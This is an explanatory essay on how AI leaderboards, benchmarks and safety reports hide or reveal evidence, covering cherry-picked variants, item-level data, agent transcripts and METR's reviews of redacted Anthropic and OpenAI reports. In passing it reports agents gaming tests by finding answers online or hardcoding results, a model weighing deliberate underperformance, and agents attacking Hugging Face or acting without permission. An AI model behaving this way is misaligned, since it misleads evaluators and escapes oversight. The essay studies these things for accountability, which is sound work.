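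Arena's operators replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. In one passage of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants; in another, they report about 50 points from 20 variants. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

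The two sides were measuring different things. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the simulation mixed chance with real differences between variants, and that its result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. By chance alone, the best of 27 equally good variants will on average score about two standard errors too high. The identical copies had a standard error of about 11 points, so chance would add about 20 points with that many votes, and less with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore require real differences in how much voters liked the variants. The operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

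LMArena is probably right that chance adds little to a model's score once the model has thousands of votes. Its September 2025 leaderboard policy also deals with part of the problem by letting every developer test several variants and marking a model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes after release (LMArena, 2025). Those votes are free of the bias because nobody used them to choose the model. If the old votes still count, though, the new ones only dilute the bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about seven.

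The operators share the scores of unreleased variants only with the developer, so readers cannot tell whether a company reached the top with its first model or its 27th. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first response skipped this point, because the unpublished scores would show how reliably each company builds good models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would help readers more, because they could then allow for the number of attempts themselves.

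Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site had officially retired only 47. In its current policy, the site promises to publish a list of all retired models.

Publishing every result does not prevent other people from repeating only the best one. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a game-based test, with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's earlier reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 99.9% score was the one that spread, usually beside a 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol from a different setup.

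## Unpublished test items and transcripts in AI evaluations

An average score does not show which items a model failed. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 questions about medicines:

| Kind of question | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a drug is for | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| How to take it | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Side effects | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Storage | 20 | 18 | 20 |
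| Dangerous combinations | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose two models both score 80%. Model A's mistakes are scattered, while Model B fails every question about dangerous drug combinations and no others. A hospital that saw only the averages might let patients use Model B unsupervised. If it saw the result for each question, it might still choose Model B but send questions about combinations to a pharmacist.

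A separate score for each kind of question would be enough here only if the evaluators had thought to sort the questions this way. Item-level results let readers group the items in ways the evaluators never considered.

### What item-level results make possible

One use is to compare two models on the same items. Suppose Model A solves 400 of 500 items (80%) and Model B solves 385 (77%). From these totals alone, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The item-level results might look like either of these:

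| | Models mostly fail the same items | Models fail unrelated items |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 375 | 310 |
| Only A right | 25 | 90 |
| Only B right | 10 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 25 |
| p-value from the paired comparison | 0.01 | 0.24 |

When two models take the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss. A split of 25 to 10 would then be unusual, but a split of 90 to 75 would not, even though both are a difference of 15 items. Readers with item-level results can therefore sometimes reach a firm conclusion without another test when the averages are inconclusive.

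Item-level results can also help reviewers find faulty items. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on any given item too. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang et al., 2026) calculates the correlation between models' results on an item and on the rest of the test for 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, using results from 66 models. The correlation was 0.84 for one item but near zero or negative for some others. A low or negative correlation doesn't prove that an item is faulty, because the item might test an unusual skill, but reviewers can use it to decide which items to read first.

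Jiang and colleagues found a different problem in a test of basic deduction from a set called bAbI. A typical item states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. The groups matched the answers almost perfectly: one contained only items with the answer "sheep", another nearly all the "wolf" items, and the third nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. Models may therefore have differed partly in which animal they were inclined to name, and not just in their ability to deduce. (The published counts for the groups add up to 1,021 items, although the paper gives the total as 1,000.)

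It is harder to prove that a model has memorised answers. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items that were public before its training and 70% of those written since. It may have memorised the public answers, or the newer items may be more difficult. If an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 65% on both, difficulty is a less likely explanation. An open-ended item with a mistake in its answer key can provide stronger evidence, because a model that repeats the mistake has probably seen the key. Jiang and colleagues treat such signs as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

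Researchers built an archive called OpenEval to show that releasing item-level results is practical. It holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, or about 67 responses per item. They want evaluators to release the items, test conditions, responses and scores by default, wherever law and ethics allow.

### How much evaluators report now

Evaluators also need a common format, or outsiders will spend weeks converting files before they can compare results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides one, along with a public collection of results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the test, the model tested and the settings used, as far as these are known. An optional second file holds the item-level results.

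The settings matter because different evaluators can get very different scores for the same model. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another.

They also used their format to check published results item by item. They reran three models on 14 public tests and compared the new scores with the official ones. On one test, the official run and the rerun used different items despite following the same instructions, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the official responses from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, but in the rerun it answered and got some items right. A reader who saw only Pythia's official average would have blamed the model for what was probably a technical fault.

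*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how completely evaluators report their settings. It counted a model's score on one measure for a specific part of a benchmark as one result, so accuracy on a test's algebra questions and accuracy on its geometry questions were two results. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For most tests, the only such settings were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of results. For agents, the survey also required details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

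An evaluator could report all of these settings and still publish only an average, with no item-level results. The survey is also limited to what its database contains, so if a developer mentioned the temperature somewhere the database did not capture, the survey would count it as missing. Much of the data comes from Every Eval Ever, so the low reporting rates in the two papers are not independent evidence.

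Developers reported fewer of the required settings than outside evaluators did. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both, developers had reported none of these settings, while outside evaluators had reported 16.6% on average. These 180 are a small part of the nearly 50,000 combinations in the survey, and for 98.2% of that total, only one side had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not take into account.

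### What transcripts show that scores do not

Item-level scores show which tasks an agent passed, but readers usually need the transcripts to see how it passed them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) completed 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published every transcript. They then used other models to search some of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour.

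In eight cases on a web research test, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. On two scientific tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the checks. In an airline customer service test, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An ordinary score does not show how serious such errors are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details can both score zero.

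The transcripts also exposed a mistake in the evaluation. The developers of the airline test, τ-bench, supplied an agent with worked examples in its instructions, and some of these were real test items. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they left that agent out of their results.

Transcripts from the same airline test show how much a score can depend on faulty tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models and found errors in 25 of the test's 50 tasks. In some, the expected answer broke the airline's policy, and in others the instructions were ambiguous or the database was wrong. On average, models passed 20.8% of all tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. This implies that they passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five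 attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them, and the test has both. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some tasks the customer wants something the airline does not allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the test counts doing nothing as a correct refusal. The corrected average of 40.0% could therefore still include undeserved passes. However, Kirgis and colleagues learned after finishing their analysis that another team had already found many of the same errors, which makes it less likely that they were too quick to blame the tasks.

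They also found a real case that resembles the hospital example. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the corrected test. But in the 13 tasks where a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but an airline would want to know about a difference that large.

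Some transcripts include a model's reasoning, which can matter even when its answers are correct. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered doing badly.

People cannot read thousands of long transcripts, so they rely on models, which make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the transcripts that their software had flagged. This shows how often the software raised false alarms but not how many transcripts it should have flagged and missed, so agents may have found the answers online in more than eight cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, acknowledges that much of what people know about these methods comes from informal experiments. Publishing the transcripts lets others repeat the search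 with better methods.

### Reasons for withholding

The most common reason for keeping items private is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may learn the answers to a published test and then score well without being able to solve similar problems. The web research test shows that publication can also spoil a test for agents with internet access, even if they weren't trained on it.

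Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. If items are published, developers can filter them out of their training data, and outsiders who also have the responses can look for signs of memorisation. This is a good answer for developers who want an honest score, but a weaker one for any who would secretly train on the test, because publication makes that easier and can't be undone. Jiang and colleagues admit that their proposed safeguards are still unproven in practice.

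The objection to publishing is strongest for new items. If a benchmark is already public, its items are available for training, and withholding a model's scores doesn't protect them. Full responses, however, may contain worked solutions that the benchmark did not include.

Some test items are hazardous, such as questions about making a pathogen or exercises in breaking into computers. The dangerous part is often the correct answer or the transcript of a successful attempt. Evaluators have good reason to withhold those, but they can usually still list by number the items a model passed.

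Transcripts may also contain private or commercial material. Real customers' requests may include names and medical details, and a company's instructions to its agent may be a trade secret. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the rest. Removing these details will be difficult, because people writing free text reveal facts about themselves that no software is designed to detect. But this reason for withholding transcripts does not apply to tests like τ-bench, where the customers are simulated.

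Evaluators also object that releasing responses takes work. Jiang and colleagues answer that the responses already exist, so releasing them mostly means converting and checking files. When evaluators withhold responses, others who need them have to repeat the runs. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs behind their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

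### Partial remedies

Evaluators do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing only an average:

| Arrangement | What readers gain | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| An outside organisation runs a hidden test | A score on items the developer should not have seen | Whether the items and answers are sound |
| The evaluators release the items after a delay | A full check, eventually | Anything in the meantime |
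| The evaluators release a random sample of items | An estimate of how many items are faulty | The remaining items |
| The evaluators release a score for each item, without its content | Paired comparisons and patterns of failure | Whether the items and answers are sound |

Keeping test items secret protects an evaluation only if they are hidden from the people who could exploit them. This was disputed in January 2025 in the case of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created and kept from the public. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day it unveiled o3. A contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of the connection.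 Epoch's associate director apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50 (items that evaluators keep back for an independent check). The hold-out set was unfinished at the time of the dispute, and the project's leader wrote that Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on that set. OpenAI was apparently going to receive the hold-out problems without their solutions. This is weaker protection than withholding the problems too, because a company can pay mathematicians to solve them.

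OpenAI verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the FrontierMath problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. A written promise not to train on the problems would still have allowed OpenAI to use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided o3's development in any way. Another commenter found this believable because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before announcing o3.

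None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But people who saw the 25% score in December had good reason to think that nobody at OpenAI had seen the problems, and a sentence of disclosure would have corrected that belief.

A hold-out set of 50 problems is also too small to reveal anything but a large advantage from access. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 250 problems its developer has seen and the 50 held out. The two scores could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance alone. If the model scored 25% on the first set and 15% on the second, nobody could be confident that access had helped.

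Running a hidden test can reveal its items to the model's developer. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, an outside organisation testing it has to send the items there. The developer then has to promise not to keep them, or the organisation has to replace them regularly.

A delayed release avoids contaminating the scores that evaluators have already published. However, developers replace models so often that a check made a year later may cover models few people still use. It would mainly show whether the evaluators' work was reliable enough to trust their next test. Evaluators should announce the release date in advance so that they cannot quietly postpone it after an embarrassing result.

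A small sample of items can be enough to reveal a problem if many of the test's items are faulty. Five random tasks from the airline test would have included at least one of the 25 faulty ones about 97% of the time. But if reviewers find nothing wrong with 20 random items from a large test, as many as 14% of all its items could still be faulty. An outsider should draw the sample, because evaluators who choose their own examples will naturally pick good ones.

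The easiest of these measures is to release a score for each numbered item, without the question or the response. Evaluators can do this on the day they publish the average. If they also label each item by subject, the hospital could see that Model B fails on dangerous combinations. If several evaluators use the same numbering, readers can make paired comparisons and recalculate the averages with excluded items put back. The usual reasons for secrecy do not justify withholding these scores, because they contain no answers for a model to memorise, no hazardous instructions and no customers' names.

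## Redacted AI safety reports and their outside reviewers

AI developers publish safety reports to explain why they consider a model safe enough to use, and they sometimes remove passages before publication. How much this matters depends on what the passage contributed to the argument. For example, a developer might argue that its new model is safe because its old model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable. If the developer removes the measurements comparing the two models' capabilities, readers have to take the conclusion on trust, but they lose almost nothing if it removes a supplier's name. Readers can't tell from the redacted report which kind of passage is missing, so they need help from someone who has seen the full text.

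### Four tests for redactions

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the passages it planned to redact. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and applied four tests to the redactions. It used the same tests for a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

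| Test | Question | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Are the published reasons right? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Mostly, though one "public safety" redaction also protected Anthropic's own security |
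| Balance | Is the loss to the public reasonable, given Anthropic's interests? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the removed passages affect METR's view of the claims? | One group did | Not much |

Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR could confirm this because it had both the redacted and unredacted versions. Without such marks, readers would have reason to doubt every paragraph, because a developer could delete an awkward sentence without leaving a visible gap.

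The material redactions in the 2025 report concerned how much more capable the new models were than earlier ones. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an estimate of "effective compute", the computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but recommended that it summarise them. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR such an estimate, and described some differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing and which claims depend on it.

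That case also shows a weakness in the materiality test, whose wording covers only redactions that are material to METR's disagreements with Anthropic. Here the redacted information helped persuade METR to agree that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1. A reviewer who applied the wording literally could find no material redactions even if the report's main conclusion depended entirely on a redacted page. METR disclosed the connection anyway, but anyone who copies the test should also ask whether redactions are material to the reviewer's agreements.

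METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, so on this point readers are trusting METR's judgement of figures that Anthropic calculated. On other matters, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and later published the list but not the answers. In one answer, Anthropic described one kind of pressure on the model during training as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

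METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed only one before finishing the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. That is weak evidence, because if one employee in five would know about a particular misstatement, METR would miss it 80% of the time with a single interview.

### Evidence that was never in the report

A developer can leave information out of a safety report without redacting anything. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of Anthropic's private answers led it to drop or soften its criticisms. METR indicated where this happened but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the answers.

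The problem was larger in METR's next review, which covered Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that there were no redactions for METR to comment on, although Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence. A reader who counted redactions would have thought this report more open than the previous one, which had five.

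Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose the lowest answer, a chance below 50%. The other five gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

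METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". This is the same mistake as counting a patient who dropped out of a trial as healthy. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing, so at most one employee in 16 (6%) thought the model met the threshold.

The missing answer matters less than the way Anthropic collected the others. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistakes that overstated the risk but not mistakes that understated it. A doctor who rechecks only the heart attacks in the treated group creates the same kind of bias. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even if everyone had honestly answered "below 50%", that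 would not establish that the risk is very low, because the answer covers an estimate of 49% as well as one of 1%.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and thought it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. Readers can weigh the second reason without access to confidential material.

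METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took the expected changes into account. It had done the same for the Opus 4.6 report, and it recommends reading the earlier version in each case. This is an improvement on 2025, when readers could not see which criticisms had disappeared. METR disclosed only that a previous version of its review had contained six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the published one.

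An agreement can also keep evidence out by limiting what the reviewers investigate. In August 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what is noted in the text. But Redwood Research lists several questions outside the agreed scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how good the company's own investigation was.

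These limits work like a trial's eligibility criteria, so a reassuring statement about redactions covers only the questions the investigators were allowed to pursue.

### Reviews that needed the company's approval

Developers usually share confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement, and several of these agreements have given them power over what the reviewer publishes.

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | Changes METR disclosed |
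|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4 and 4.1 report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | None |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | None to its conclusions or tone |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto the whole review | One minor criticism reworded to reveal less |
| Review of the section on automated research, 2026 | Anthropic could veto the whole review | None |

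In the OpenAI case, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

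The last column of the table shows that the companies asked for few changes to what METR had written, which is somewhat reassuring. But a reviewer who knows that a company must approve the text may write more cautiously from the start, and a record of edits would not show that.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, which is some evidence that the company did not use its veto to suppress criticism. Under these terms, published criticism is more informative than published praise, because the company could have blocked it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

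METR also has reasons to stay on good terms with developers, since a reviewer that lost access to their models could do much less. It takes no payment for this work, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free usage.

### The Frontier Risk Report and silent withdrawal

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

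None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which removed the main weakness of the earlier reviews. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out several other limits:

- A company could withdraw, without METR disclosing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
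- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

A company's right to withdraw without public notice creates the same problem as an unpublished drug trial. If a drug company runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well, both papers may be accurate, but together they make the drug look better than it is. Silent withdrawals could make an industry look better in the same way. Suppose METR examined ten companies and found a serious problem at four of them. Two of those four then withdraw, as does one of the other six because it is short of staff. The published assessment would show a serious problem at two of seven companies instead of four of ten.

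| | Companies | With a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Withdrew | 3 | 2 |
| In the published report | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Readers who know that three of the ten companies withdrew can calculate worst-case bounds of 20% to 50%, meaning that between two and five companies had a serious problem. Without knowing about the withdrawals, they have no reason to doubt the 29%.

There is no sign that any company withdrew from the real assessment. But the terms would have kept a withdrawal secret, so readers cannot tell from the list of four participants how many companies started.

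Medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone so that outsiders can notice when results are missing, although registration does not force them to publish. The terms of the METR review of Opus 4.6 offered a similar safeguard. Anthropic could veto the review, but METR could say publicly at any point in the process that it was under way, and if METR did so, outsiders could notice if the review never appeared. In this respect, it was more transparent than the review that nobody could block.

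METR could easily fix this by publishing the list of companies at the start, or at least the number that withdrew. Some companies might then refuse to take part, which would be a real loss because these four gave METR more non-public information than companies had in its earlier evaluations. Still, a refusal at the start reveals less about a company and biases the result less than a withdrawal after the assessor has seen its data.

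Under the rule on redactions, a company may have removed material without a note saying so. METR acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals. It also admits that deciding which redactions were relevant was subjective, and that its need for good relationships affected how hard it pushed back.

Reviewers are usually right to leave out claims they cannot solidly defend. Doing so biases a report only if they hold unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, and METR does not discuss whether it also left out weak claims that favoured the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed for robust accountability and wants clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

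### When most of the evidence is redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 gave readers much less of the evidence. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The interval was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

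*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, from uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's statement on redactions. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the missing material. It provided a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

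METR applied the materiality test and reported that the redactions were highly material. That is far more useful than silence, but readers still cannot see the redacted evidence. METR also explained that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers than those of 2025. Readers need a reviewer only to read a single clear measurement accurately and confirm that it supports the claim, but if the removed evidence is ambiguous, they need the reviewer's judgement, and another expert with the same documents might have reached a different answer. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

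Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument for withholding hazardous test items is similar.

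The argument is reasonable, but outsiders will find it hard to test. A method that speeds up AI research is both a danger in the wrong hands and an advantage over competitors, so a company that cared only about profit would redact the same passages and could give the same explanation.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi especially regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop research from accelerating further. METR reported finding none that would do so, but readers cannot check this claim, one of the most consequential in the assessment. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already passed the point its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not yet published its own analysis of where it stood under the policy, so the redacted evidence bears directly on whether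 it is keeping its commitments.

Anthropic has good reason to keep these details from competitors, but that does not justify relying on a single reviewer. It could show the same evidence to a second team under the same confidentiality terms and let that team publish its own estimate. If both teams estimated a factor of about two, readers would have much better grounds for believing it, and competitors would have learned nothing new.

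### What standards and laws require

Developers can disclose a great deal about a dangerous test without publishing the dangerous part. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for doing this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 60% on a private biology test. Readers cannot tell whether that is alarming. Under STREAM, the developer would also explain:

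- what the test measures and how that relates to a real threat
- how people wrote and graded the questions
- what the evaluators did to get the model's best performance
- how human experts or novices scored on the same test
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion

A model's score of 60% looks much more serious if experts scored 40% than if they scored 95%. Publishing these scores would not reveal how to make a weapon. The STREAM reporting standard is voluntary, and a developer can meet it with a badly designed test, but readers would then have a better chance of noticing the flaws.

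California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It allows them to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers that redact must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

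The law therefore covers roughly the first two of METR's tests, scope and justification. It does not require developers to disclose whether a redaction was material or to have an independent person read the full text. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can also leave out most of its evidence without redacting anything, as Anthropic did with its staff survey. Keeping the records is still useful because, if a model later causes harm, investigators may be able to compare what the developer knew with what it published.

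New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety plan for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years, and to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Requiring developers to keep detailed test records would help readers more than requiring them to keep the full text of a report, because the full text may contain only averages.

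The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signing the code is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

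How much the European arrangement helps readers depends on what the AI Office does with the full reports. If it had the staff to check them and published its disagreements, it could do for every signatory what METR has done for a few companies. If it just files the reports, the public will have only the developers' summaries.

### How much developers publish

Many models have no published safety results to redact. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, looked at 857 releases of Chinese models and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%). Some developers may have tested their models without publishing the results, so the share of models tested could be anywhere from 3.6% to 100%. SemiAnalysis had no comparable figure for American models, so readers cannot conclude from its count that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

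Official testing can be just as hard to inspect. As of September 2026, the US government had not published its framework for testing AI models. Without the framework, readers who saw an announcement that a model had passed would not know which dangers the government had tested for or what result counted as a failure.

Outside review of safety reports is also largely optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not done so and thinks it should at least request one next time.

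Outsiders can sometimes test a model without the developer's help. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which let anyone download many of their models. The companies could not veto the results or withdraw from the evaluation. But METR could measure only the released models' capabilities. It could not learn what the developers had found in their own tests or how they were using more capable models internally.
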